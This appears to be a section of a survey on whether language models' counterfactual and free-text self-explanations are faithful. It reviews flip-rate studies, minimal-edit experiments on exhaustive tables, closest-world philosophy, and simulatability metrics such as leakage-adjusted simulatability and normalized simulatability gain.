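Because a failed counterfactual is easy to detect, a user can discard it and ask for another. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Mind the Gap*. They tested models with 1 to 70 billion weights on three classification tasks and found, like the others, that counterfactuals often fail to change the answer. So they had the model write candidates at a high temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, because at a temperature of zero it would mostly repeat the same failed edit. They then checked whether each candidate was valid.

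They also introduced a formula to estimate how many tries a valid counterfactual will take. The elementary version of such an estimate assumes that every try succeeds with the same probability $p$, whatever happened on the others. The chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is then

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

and to reach a chance of $c$, the number of tries must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1 - c)}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

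A model that succeeds half the time needs five tries to reach a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time needs 29.

The assumption matters because an average over a whole dataset can be misleading. A model whose counterfactuals work 50 percent of the time on average may have an even chance on every text, or it may always succeed on half the texts and never on the rest. Five tries will usually be enough in the first case, but in the second, no number of tries will help with the texts where it always fails. $p$ therefore has to come from repeated tries on similar inputs.

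Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. If the model's answer to the same edited text varies from run to run, one of many candidates may pass the check by luck, so a candidate that passes is worth testing again. Because that candidate was chosen for passing, its success is also weaker evidence that the model could predict what would change its answer.

The method is still useful to someone who just wants a working counterfactual, and it takes little compute. Randl and colleagues compared it with SHAP, a standard way to measure the importance of each part of an input. SHAP runs the model on many versions of the input with different parts missing, and scores each word by the average change in the output when that word is added back. In the review above, suppose "positive" counts as 1 and "unknown" as 0. For the model that needs either adjective, the output rises by 1 when the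 first adjective is added back and doesn't change with the second, so each adjective averages one half over the two possible orders. For the model that needs both, the output rises only when the second is added back, and each average is again one half. SHAP therefore gives the adjectives identical scores in two models that behave differently.

According to the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a SHAP explanation takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model, depending on the length of the text and how much the model's output varies. Each attempt at a counterfactual takes two calls, one to write it and one to check it, although the first is slow because the model must write a whole text. On average, the counterfactual method of Randl and colleagues was 16 times faster than SHAP. SHAP gives more information, however, because it scores every word, while a counterfactual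 describes one alternative.

Randl and colleagues are less hopeful about explanations in which the model picks out parts of the input. The selected parts largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully reflect the model's decisions. The researchers suggest that the model is predicting, from its training data, what an explanation should look like. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) examines the separate question of agreement with people on three tasks, including the detection of forced labour.

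### Model size and validity

The differences between models raise the question of whether size alone explains them. It is hard to tell when the models come from different companies, so Kalyvas and colleagues compared models within two families: four versions of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion weights, and six of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 1.5 to 72 billion. All ten classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The researchers set the temperature to zero and measured the flip rate, the share of counterfactuals that changed the model's answer:

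$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is an original text, $x_i'$ is the model's edited version, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they don't. The formula uses only the model's own answers. In an example from the paper, a model says that "An animal is running outside" entails that a dog is chasing a ball across a field. This is wrong, since the animal could be a horse. The model then changes the animal to a cat and answers that there is no entailment, which counts as a success.

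The researchers asked for counterfactuals in three ways. The plain request told the model which label the text had received and asked for a minimal edit that would reverse it. Another version kept the original classification in the conversation while the model wrote its edit. In the rationale-first version, the model listed the words responsible for its answer and then changed only words from that list. The table gives the flip rates for the plain and rationale-first requests, in percent:

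| Model | Reviews, plain | Reviews, rationale first | Entailment, plain | Entailment, rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 3 | 4 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama 3 3B | 44 | 46 | 21 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80 | 94 | 65 | 64 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82 | 89 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 17 | 12 | 53 | 55 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 22 | 29 | 55 | 72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65 | 81 | 80 | 85 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81 | 74 | 84 | 84 |
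| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92 | 82 | 95 | 90 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94 | 83 | 94 | 92 |

Across all settings, model size and flip rate had a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always had a higher flip rate. After controlling for task, model family and type of request, Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in model size is associated with an increase in flip rate of about 12 percentage points.

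That figure is an average, and gains must shrink as the success rate approaches 100 percent. Llama 3 70B is about three doublings larger than the 8B version, which would imply a gain of about 37 points, but with the plain request it gained only 2 on reviews and 22 on entailment. The researchers' other estimate, that each doubling in size roughly doubles the odds of success, fits this pattern better. Under that estimate, a model that succeeds half the time would rise to 67 percent after one doubling and 80 percent after two, but one already at 90 percent would rise only to 95 after one doubling. The researchers describe both estimates as summaries of their data, since the same tasks and model families recur throughout.

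Larger models may have higher flip rates for more than one reason. A very small model may write a poor edit, or write a good one and then misclassify the result. If Llama 3 1B called almost every review positive, hardly any edit could change its answer, and its 3 percent flip rate would be weak evidence of how well it edits.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of each model's edits fell on passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. This share also rose with model size (rank correlation 0.78). On reviews, it averaged 30 percent for the smallest Qwen model and 59 percent for the largest. Model size was much less related to how close the edited text stayed to the original.

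Asking for a rationale first produced the edits closest to the original and the edits that best matched the human evidence, each in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The paper concludes that these better-looking explanations are less faithful. This holds for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, but on reviews all four Llama models and the 3B and 7B Qwen models did better with a rationale. Averaged over all combinations, the flip rate was 63 percent with a rationale and 62 percent with the plain request. Keeping the original classification in view gave the highest average, 65 percent. The abstract's milder claim that a rationale "does not consistently improve faithfulness" fits these figures better.

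The trade-off is clearest for Qwen 2.5 32B on reviews. When it gave a rationale first, the share of its edits on human-marked evidence rose from 43 to 60 percent and its texts stayed closer to the originals, but its flip rate fell from 92 to 82 percent. Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that such edits reflect the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision. The flip rate may also have fallen because the model could change only the words it had listed. If it listed "wonderful" but overlooked "brilliant", no small change to the listed word would make the review negative.

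## Minimality of counterfactuals

A flip rate counts every edit that changes the model's answer, however large the edit. Suppose the clinician's model had proposed a blood pressure of 90 instead of 110. If the model predicts a low risk at 90, the counterfactual is valid, but the clinician learns only that the answer changes somewhere between 90 and 135. A valid edit to 110 narrows that range by almost half. If no smaller change would have changed the answer, she also knows where the model's decision boundary lies for this patient.

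A minimal counterfactual like this is harder for a model to produce than a merely valid one, and much harder for anyone else to check.

### Closest possible worlds

The preference for small changes comes partly from philosophy. Nobody thinks the sentence "If she had struck the match, it would have lit" is false just because, in some imaginable worlds where she strikes it, the match is wet or the room has no oxygen. On the received view, as Kment describes it in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, the sentence is true if the match lights in all the closest worlds where she strikes it, meaning those most like ours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker made major contributions to this view. Lewis published his book *Counterfactuals* in 1973.

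Lewis needed closeness to determine what stays the same when one thing changes. A counterfactual self-explanation hardly needs it for that, because the edited input is already complete. "At 110, I would have predicted low risk" is true or false regardless of whether 125 would also have led to that prediction. The demand for the smallest change came from a different use of closeness. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, used it to choose among the many counterfactuals that are true of the same decision.

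They were writing about automated decisions, such as loan refusals, and about the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which in their view contained no binding right to an explanation. A model may have millions of variables, and its internal state would be extremely hard to explain to a layperson, so they proposed telling people what would have changed the decision instead. Someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 might learn that £45,000 would have been enough. This could help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. The size of the change matters for that last purpose. An income of £1 million would probably also have been enough, but few applicants could use that information.

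There is some evidence that closeness also helps people learn. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports that people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones, though the setting was abstract.

Wachter and colleagues turned the search for the closest counterfactual into an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \left(f(x') - y'\right)^2 + d(x, x')$$

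Here $x$ is the original case, $x'$ is the counterfactual, $f(x')$ is the model's output for it, $y'$ is the desired output, and $d$ measures distance. The first part of the sum grows as $f(x')$ moves away from $y'$, and the second grows as $x'$ moves away from $x$. A program solves for $x'$ repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time to give the first part more weight, until it finds a good enough solution.

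The result depends heavily on how $d$ measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With plain squared distances, a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3 would have needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. This happened because a one-point change in grade average counted the same as a one-point change in exam score, although exam scores vary far more. When the researchers adjusted for how much each feature varies, the same student needed a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

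This problem is common. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that defining a distance between cases is a key difficulty, because different features rarely have meaningfully comparable scales.

### A lookup table of every answer

To check minimality in full, Mayne and colleagues built three small datasets, each with every combination of its features' permitted values.

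| Dataset | Question | Features and number of values | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? | Age (80), education (24) | 1,920 |
| House prices | Does this house cost more than $1.5 million? | Area (20), bedrooms (5), bathrooms (4), floors (4) | 1,600 |
| Heart disease | Does this patient have heart disease? | Age (11), sex (2), systolic blood pressure (8), cholesterol (11) | 1,936 |

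The study tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model first answered the question for every case.

The researchers then continued each conversation in two separate ways. In one, they asked the model to revise the case so that it would have given the other answer, with no limit on the size of the change. In the other, they asked for the smallest such change, one that would land "just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained how they would measure distance. Both requests listed the permitted values. The researchers already had the model's answer to every possible edit, so they could check the replies without running the model again.

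Write $z$ for the original case, $\mathcal{Z}$ for the whole dataset, $f$ for the model's answer and $y'$ for the other answer. A minimal counterfactual $z_M$ is a case that satisfies

$$z_M \in \arg\min_{z' \in \mathcal{Z}} d(z, z') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z') = y'$$

In other words, it is as close to $z$ as any case that receives the other answer. The excess distance of the model's own edit $z'$ is how much further it goes than it had to:

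$$ED = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M)$$

For $d$ the researchers chose Gower's distance, partly because language models can calculate it fairly reliably. It takes the difference in each feature as a fraction of that feature's full range, then averages these fractions over all $p$ features:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

The result runs from 0 for identical cases to 1 for opposite extremes. (The paper's appendix first prints a more general formula that actually measures similarity, so that identical cases would score 1. The simplified version here is the distance.)

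Take an invented house with 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 2 floors and 3,000 square feet, which a model prices below $1.5 million. Suppose the nearest house that it prices above that figure is the same house with 4,500 square feet. Areas in the dataset run from 500 to 10,000, so the distance is $1{,}500 / 9{,}500$ divided by four, or about 0.04. The largest house in the dataset has 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors and 10,000 square feet. Its distance from the original is

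$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{2}{4} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{7{,}000}{9{,}500}\right) \approx 0.64$$

| Edited house | Distance | Valid? | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 sq ft, otherwise unchanged | 0.013 | No | None, because the edit is invalid |
| 4,500 sq ft, otherwise unchanged | 0.039 | Yes | 0 |
| 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors, 10,000 sq ft | 0.643 | Yes | 0.603 |

Confirming that 4,500 square feet is minimal would take only four runs. Adding or removing a bedroom adds at least 0.0625 to the distance, and a bathroom or a floor adds more, so the only closer houses are those that differ in area alone, by 500 or 1,000 square feet either way. The result also depends heavily on the distance measure, which counts one extra bathroom as much as about 3,170 extra square feet, enough to more than double this house. Most builders would not consider those changes equal, and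 with their idea of a small change, a different edit might be minimal.

### Valid edits and minimal edits

The table gives the percentage of valid edits. In each cell, the first figure is for the request with no limit and the second for the request for a minimal edit.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 → 50 | 100 → 15 | 100 → 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 15 | 100 → 10 | 100 → 25 |
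| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89 → 11 | 92 → 13 | 94 → 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93 → 10 | 78 → 21 | 91 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 → 67 | 100 → 18 | 100 → 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 → 52 | 100 → 19 | 100 → 19 |
| o3 | 100 → 50 | 100 → 40 | 100 → 32 |

Average validity across the seven models fell from 97.14 to 36.30 percent on the income questions, from about 96 to 20 percent on house prices, and from 98 to 27 percent on heart disease.

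The models' unrestricted edits were nearly always valid but much larger than necessary. On all three datasets, every one of o3's edits changed its answer, but the average excess distance was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. An excess of 0.50 is half the distance between the two most different patients in the dataset. When o3 had to raise a house's predicted price, it returned the largest possible house in 46 percent of cases. On heart disease, 34 percent of its edits were also at an extreme of the dataset.

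When Llama 3.3 70B had to raise an income prediction above $50,000, its counterfactual was often someone between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree. This looks more like a description of a typical well-paid American than an explanation of why the model had classified a particular person as earning less.

When asked for a minimal edit, the models mostly made the opposite mistake and changed too little to cross the decision boundary. Still, the average share of exact matches, where the edit was one of the closest valid ones, rose from 2.89 to 14.9 percent across the seven models and three datasets. The best single result was 31.5 percent, from Gemma 2 27B on the income dataset.

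Those figures imply that a little over half of the valid edits under this request were exactly minimal, since only about 28 percent of all edits were valid. However, the successes were mostly cases that already lay near the boundary. A model that always adds 500 square feet will find the minimal edit for a house 500 square feet short of the boundary without locating the boundary.

The same selection affects the excess distances, which Mayne and colleagues average over valid edits only. Under the minimal request, o3's average excess distance fell to 0.02 or less on income and house prices and about 0.02 on heart disease. But o3 now failed on most of the cases where it had previously overshot, so the drop doesn't mean that its edits improved on those cases. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also leaves out how far the invalid edits fell short.

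They call the overall pattern a trade-off between validity and minimality. The two properties are compatible in principle, since the closest valid case has both. But a model that can't predict where its decision boundary lies has to trade one for the other, because any step closer to the original case may restore the original answer.

Users can detect an invalid edit more easily than one that goes too far. A clinician who believed an invalid edit might recommend a treatment that leaves the model's prediction unchanged, but she could discover the error by running the model once on the edited input. An edit that goes too far would pass that test, and she would have to try smaller edits to discover that it was larger than necessary and had shown her little.

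The pattern survived several changes to the experiment. Llama 3.3 70B gave similar results on house prices with twenty rewordings of each request, and none of the rewordings produced edits that were both valid and minimal. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference overall, though it produced the somewhat lower DeepSeek validity rates mentioned earlier. Three other ways of measuring distance, tried with Llama 3.3 70B, left validity under the minimal request at 12 or 13 percent, compared with 15 percent for Gower's distance. (The paper presents that comparison as a test on house prices, but its figures for Gower's distance match the model's income results.)

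### Why the small edits fail

Sensitivity to wording appears to explain few of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits on the income questions. If the model had no stable decision boundary, and its prediction for a given person varied with the wording of the question, an edit could fail by chance. Mayne and colleagues checked this with their fifty rewordings of the income question. Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4 percent failed under all fifty. Llama's validity on these questions was 15 percent, and counting every edit that succeeded under at least one wording as valid would raise it only to about 23 percent. The test covers one model and one dataset.

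A model might also be unable to work out which of two edits is smaller. The researchers gave each model a house and four alternatives, and asked which alternative was closest by Gower's distance. Over 1,000 trials, where guessing would score 25 percent, Gemma 2 27B scored 58 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 scored 71 or 72 percent. The two DeepSeek models scored 99 and nearly 100 percent, and o3 made no mistakes. These last three models reason at length before they answer, yet most of their minimal edits to houses were invalid. Trouble with distances would not explain invalid edits anyway, because a model that could predict its own answers but measured distance badly would still choose an edit that changed its answer, though a larger one than necessary.

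The remaining explanation is that the models cannot predict their own answers, or do not try to. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before proposing edits to houses. The model took into account that the edit should be small, but never explicitly considered how it would classify the revised house. It often wrote as if some other program that it could not examine would set the price. In one example, it relied on general facts about the housing market, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price.

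The researchers then wrote a six-step prompt that asked the model to predict its own answers. The model had to propose an edit, imagine seeing the revised house in a new session, and predict its answer. If that answer differed from the original one, it had to move the edit closer to the original house, and if not, further away. After repeating this for at least five candidates, it had to return the closest one it believed to be valid. The prompt also warned the model that a separate copy of itself would judge the result.

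DeepSeek-R1 70B followed the steps and did make predictions about itself, but its validity on house prices rose only from 21.44 to 23.34 percent, and its average excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. The researchers had the impression that many of the predictions were wrong. In a printed example, the model starts from a house of 10,000 square feet with 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms and 3 floors. It writes that losing 500 square feet "might be enough" to bring the price below $1.5 million, and then that its "internal model" confirms this. Its only grounds for the prediction are the general link between size and price. It also does not divide its distances by four as it should, though this does not affect which single change is smallest.

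Reasoning texts are imperfect evidence, since a model might predict its own answer without writing the prediction down. The invalid edits are better evidence that it predicts badly, whether or not it writes its predictions down. The six-step prompt was a single attempt with one model on one dataset, so it does not show that models cannot predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues leave that question open, but they suspect that ordinary training does not reward models for learning how they would answer in a separate session, and that accurate self-prediction will probably need new training objectives.

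In the meantime, a user can search for the boundary herself. If the original house has 3,000 square feet and the model's counterfactual has 10,000, she can test a size about halfway between and keep halving the range, which takes at most four runs to narrow it to 500 square feet. This finds a size at which the answer changes, though a smaller change, perhaps to another feature, might also change it. But the resulting counterfactual comes more from her search than from the model's self-explanation.

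### More than one smallest edit

The phrase "the minimal counterfactual" suggests that there is exactly one, which philosophers have disputed since the 1970s. Stalnaker held that there is always a single closest possible world. Lewis thought that several could tie, and that there might be no closest world at all. For the second claim, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of imagining that a one-inch line had been longer. For any length above one inch, there is another that is closer to one inch but still above it, so no world with a longer line is the closest. Stalnaker replied that in most contexts people ignore differences below some threshold, such as a millimetre, and that there is therefore a closest world.

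The datasets of Mayne and colleagues have such a threshold built in, because areas change in steps of 500 square feet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* points out that a closest world always exists when there are only finitely many worlds. So every case has a closest valid edit, provided that the model gives the other answer for at least one case in the dataset.

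Several edits can still tie for the smallest. Adding one bathroom to a house and adding one floor are equally large changes by Gower's distance, at about 0.083 each. If either is enough to raise the predicted price above $1.5 million, and no smaller change is, both edits are minimal. A model that returns either one is scored as an exact match, but a reader who sees only the bathroom edit may not realize that the number of floors mattered just as much. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) calls the existence of several valid counterfactuals the "Rashomon effect" and notes that it is unclear which of them, or how many, to show the user.

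Wachter and colleagues recommend showing several different counterfactuals in many situations, even if some are not the closest. In an example they borrow from early expert systems, a program recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit. Either lower inflation or no trade deficit would have changed the recommendation, so showing only one of these counterfactuals leaves out half of the reason.

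The closest edit may also be impossible to act on. In the law school data, once the program had to choose one of the two recorded values for race, the counterfactuals for Black students included changing their race to white. This was evidence that the network was biased, but a student could not use it as advice. Wachter and colleagues add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

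Even a correct minimal edit does not show what happens if the input changes further. People naturally read "If you had worked five more hours a week, you would have got the loan" as a threshold and assume that ten more hours would also work. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that in random forests, a common type of model, a further increase in hours can turn the approval back into a rejection. The clinician runs the same risk when she infers from one valid edit where the boundary lies.

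### Minimal edits to ordinary text

In ordinary text, nobody can run the model on every alternative. If a film review has 100 words and each could be replaced with any of 10,000 others, there are about a million ways to replace one word and about 500 billion ways to replace two, not counting edits that add, delete or reorder words.

It is also unclear what "smaller" means. Inserting "not" into a sentence changes few letters but may reverse its meaning, which a full paraphrase may preserve. Researchers can count changed characters or words, or use a second program to score how similar two texts are in meaning, but these measures may rank the same edits differently.

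The smallest edit might not be a good explanation. Wachter and colleagues compare the search for close counterfactuals with work on fooling image classifiers, where barely visible changes make a program assign a picture to an entirely different class. The altered pictures seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images, so Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual should describe a world that is possible as well as close. A language model might similarly change its verdict on a review because of an odd misspelling, which would reveal a weakness in the model but little about how it assessed the film. Large edits can also be unrealistic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a diagnosis that changes only after an excessive or implausible edit may not give doctors a useful explanation.

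### Minimality and model ability

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on their task. Under the minimal request, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity on income, o3 on house prices and DeepSeek-R1 32B on heart disease. This seems to conflict with the strong link between model size and flip rate that Kalyvas and colleagues reported.

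The range of model sizes partly explains this. Flip rates improved mostly below about 32 billion weights, and the smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion. Their models also had little room to improve when they could edit freely, because validity already averaged more than 95 percent on each dataset.

The two studies also test different abilities. Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal edits, but a model can satisfy that request in a film review by changing "awful" to "fantastic". This changes only one word but probably goes far past the decision boundary, so the model doesn't need to know exactly where the boundary lies. In a table of numbers, the smallest change that flips the answer lands right beside the boundary, so the model has to know where the boundary is. The flip rate doesn't measure how far an edit goes, and the closeness of the edited texts to the originals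 was only weakly related to model size, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Larger models may therefore be much better at changing their own answers without being any better at locating the boundary.

However, seven models are too few to rule out a trend, and o3's 40 percent on house prices was nearly twice the next best result. All seven date from 2024 or 2025. The study by Kalyvas and colleagues appeared in September 2026 but used older models, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the complete-table experiment on models from 2026.

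## Explanations as aids to predicting the model

The free-text rationale for the heart patient contained only the claims that he is 60, that his blood pressure is above the healthy range, and that both make heart disease more likely. Unlike a counterfactual, it did not include a new input to test. The clinician can still test it by showing it to an observer, describing a second patient, asking the observer to predict how the model will classify that patient, and then running the model to check the prediction. The observer works out what the rationale implies, so nobody has to agree beforehand on what each sentence claims.

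One correct prediction is weak evidence that the explanation helped, since the observer might have guessed it from general medical knowledge or from the model's first answer. Researchers therefore collect many predictions, some made with the explanation and some without. Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's answers. The explanation's contribution is the improvement over predictions made without it.

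### From the same input to related ones

Around 2020, researchers mostly judged models' written explanations by how closely they resembled people's. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, objected that this can reward the wrong explanation. If the correct answer is A but the model chooses B, an explanation that argues for A will look more human, even though it does not support the model's choice. They instead measured how much an explanation helped an observer, a small language model they trained for the task, predict the model's output.

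Using an explanation to predict the same answer it explained caused a new problem, because the explanation could give the answer away. One question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone who reads that can pick "exhaustion" from the options without learning anything about the model. Hase and colleagues call this leakage, and estimate that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another.

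They did not treat leakage as a fault, because a good explanation will often mention the answer. They sorted the explanations by whether the observer could name the answer from the explanation alone, averaged the improvement in accuracy within each group, and gave the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{not leaking}}\right)$$

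Suppose that 900 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 10 points, while another 100 don't leak and raise it by 2. The ordinary average is 9.2 points, but the adjusted score is 6.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) avoided most of this problem in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by asking observers to predict the model's answers to different inputs. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. They call this counterfactual simulatability. A "counterfactual" here is a related input that someone else has chosen, and the model's answer to it may or may not change.

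They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes/no questions and explain their answers, then used the same models to write ten follow-up questions for each explanation. Human annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each follow-up, and the researchers dropped those where it did not. Precision is the share of correct predictions among the rest:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h_e(x') = f(x')\right]$$

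Here $C^*$ is the set of remaining follow-ups, $h_e(x')$ is the answer the observer infers from explanation $e$, and $f(x')$ is the model's actual answer.

The annotators sometimes disagreed about what belonged in $C^*$. One explanation gave the average lifespans of monkeys and humans to show that a monkey would not outlive a human. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model would compare lifespans again. Others thought it was not, because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. The test still depends on the annotators' interpretation, but researchers can measure how often the annotators disagree.

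Precision on the yes/no questions was about 80 percent. In one failure, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, but then said that it is not hard to find pork belly there. Precision fell from 83 to 38 percent when the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, which shows that the test can detect bad explanations. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.02), which supports the earlier warning that a convincing explanation need not be faithful.

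The 80 percent figure is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the same answers without the explanations.

### A hummingbird, a pea and a dollar bill

A related input can also be too distant from the original for the explanation to help predict the answer. Chen and colleagues' prompts include a made-up example in which a robot says that a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram, so the bird could not balance a scale with one pea on it. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. To predict the robot's answer, the observer needs the robot's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't give.

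If the robot believes a bill weighs 5 grams, it will answer "no". An observer who knows a bill weighs about 1 gram will predict "yes", and the explanation will fail the test even though the robot reasoned exactly as it described. Chen and colleagues recognized this problem, but finding out what the model believed about every follow-up would have taken too long, so they told annotators to rely on the explanation where it was relevant and on their own knowledge elsewhere.

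*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, uses this example to argue that distant questions mostly test whether the observer and the model know the same facts. Their study keeps the two inputs close together and restores the comparison with predictions made without the explanation.

### Normalized simulatability gain

The researchers turned records from six existing tables into short descriptions. The models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would soon leave, whether a person earned more than $50,000, and whether a bank customer would open a savings product. The employee data were synthetic, and the other five tables described real people. The researchers paired each record with another from the same table that differed in at most two features. Because they picked the second record from the table instead of editing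 the first, the pairs avoided impossible combinations, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. A seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas for self-driving cars, paired by a separate rule. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all.

Eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families gave answers and explained them. Five language models, some of them also among the eighteen, acted as observers. Each observer saw the first case, the model's answer to it and the second case. It then predicted the model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

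A gain of eight points is more impressive for an observer who was already right 90 percent of the time than for one who was right half the time, because fewer errors remained to correct. The researchers therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If observers' accuracy rises from 75 to 83 percent, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is $0.08 / 0.25$, or 32 percent. The same eight-point rise from 50 percent would give an NSG of 16 percent. A score of 100 percent means observers made every prediction correctly with the explanations, and a negative score means they did better without them.

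The gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The table shows six of them, averaged over the five observers, with all figures in percent except the gain in points:

| Model explained | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 |
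| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 |

The best explanations reduced the observers' errors by a net of about a third. For example, if the number of wrong predictions out of 100 fell from 25 to 17, the explanations may have corrected 12 errors and caused 4 new ones.

Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, usefulness showed no clear trend with size. Gemma 3 4B did slightly better than the 27B version, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer reasoning before the answer made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for the user helped observers more than their full chains of thought, which were over five times as long.

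The prompt also asked each model to list the most important factors, and the observers saw this list along with the prose explanation. The prose alone might have helped them less than the two did together.

### What the observers learned

Without the explanations, the observers predicted too many changes in the model's answers. When the model gave the same answer to both cases, one observer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, predicted a different answer 35 percent of the time without the explanation and 18 percent with it. All five observers made this error less often with explanations. The model probably kept its answer in at least half of the pairs, because the cases were so similar. If so, the reduction in this error accounts for at least 8.6 of the 10.9 points by which explanations raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy.

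An explanation can be useful mainly because it identifies factors that do not affect the model's decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues give the example of a hiring model whose explanation rules out gender and race as factors. An observer would expect the same decision for an otherwise identical applicant of another gender, and that prediction will be correct if the model behaves as described.

The score also depends on the observer. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash predicted 78 to 79 percent of answers correctly without explanations and gained only about 5 points from them, while the three weaker observers gained 11 to 12. Normalization does not remove the difference. On these figures, the normalized gain is about 24 percent for GPT-5 mini and 34 percent for the weakest observer, Qwen3-32B. The observers broadly agreed on which models explained themselves best, but a model with an NSG of 30 percent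 could score lower with observers as strong as the best models of late 2026.

The choice of data matters even more. Averaged over all 18 models, the gain was 42.8 percent on the diabetes questions and 6.0 percent on the self-driving dilemmas. On those dilemmas, explanations from every Gemma 3 model and the two smallest Qwen models made the predictions worse, with a score of −30.4 percent for Gemma 3 12B. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, the gain shrank as the researchers allowed the two cases to differ in more features.

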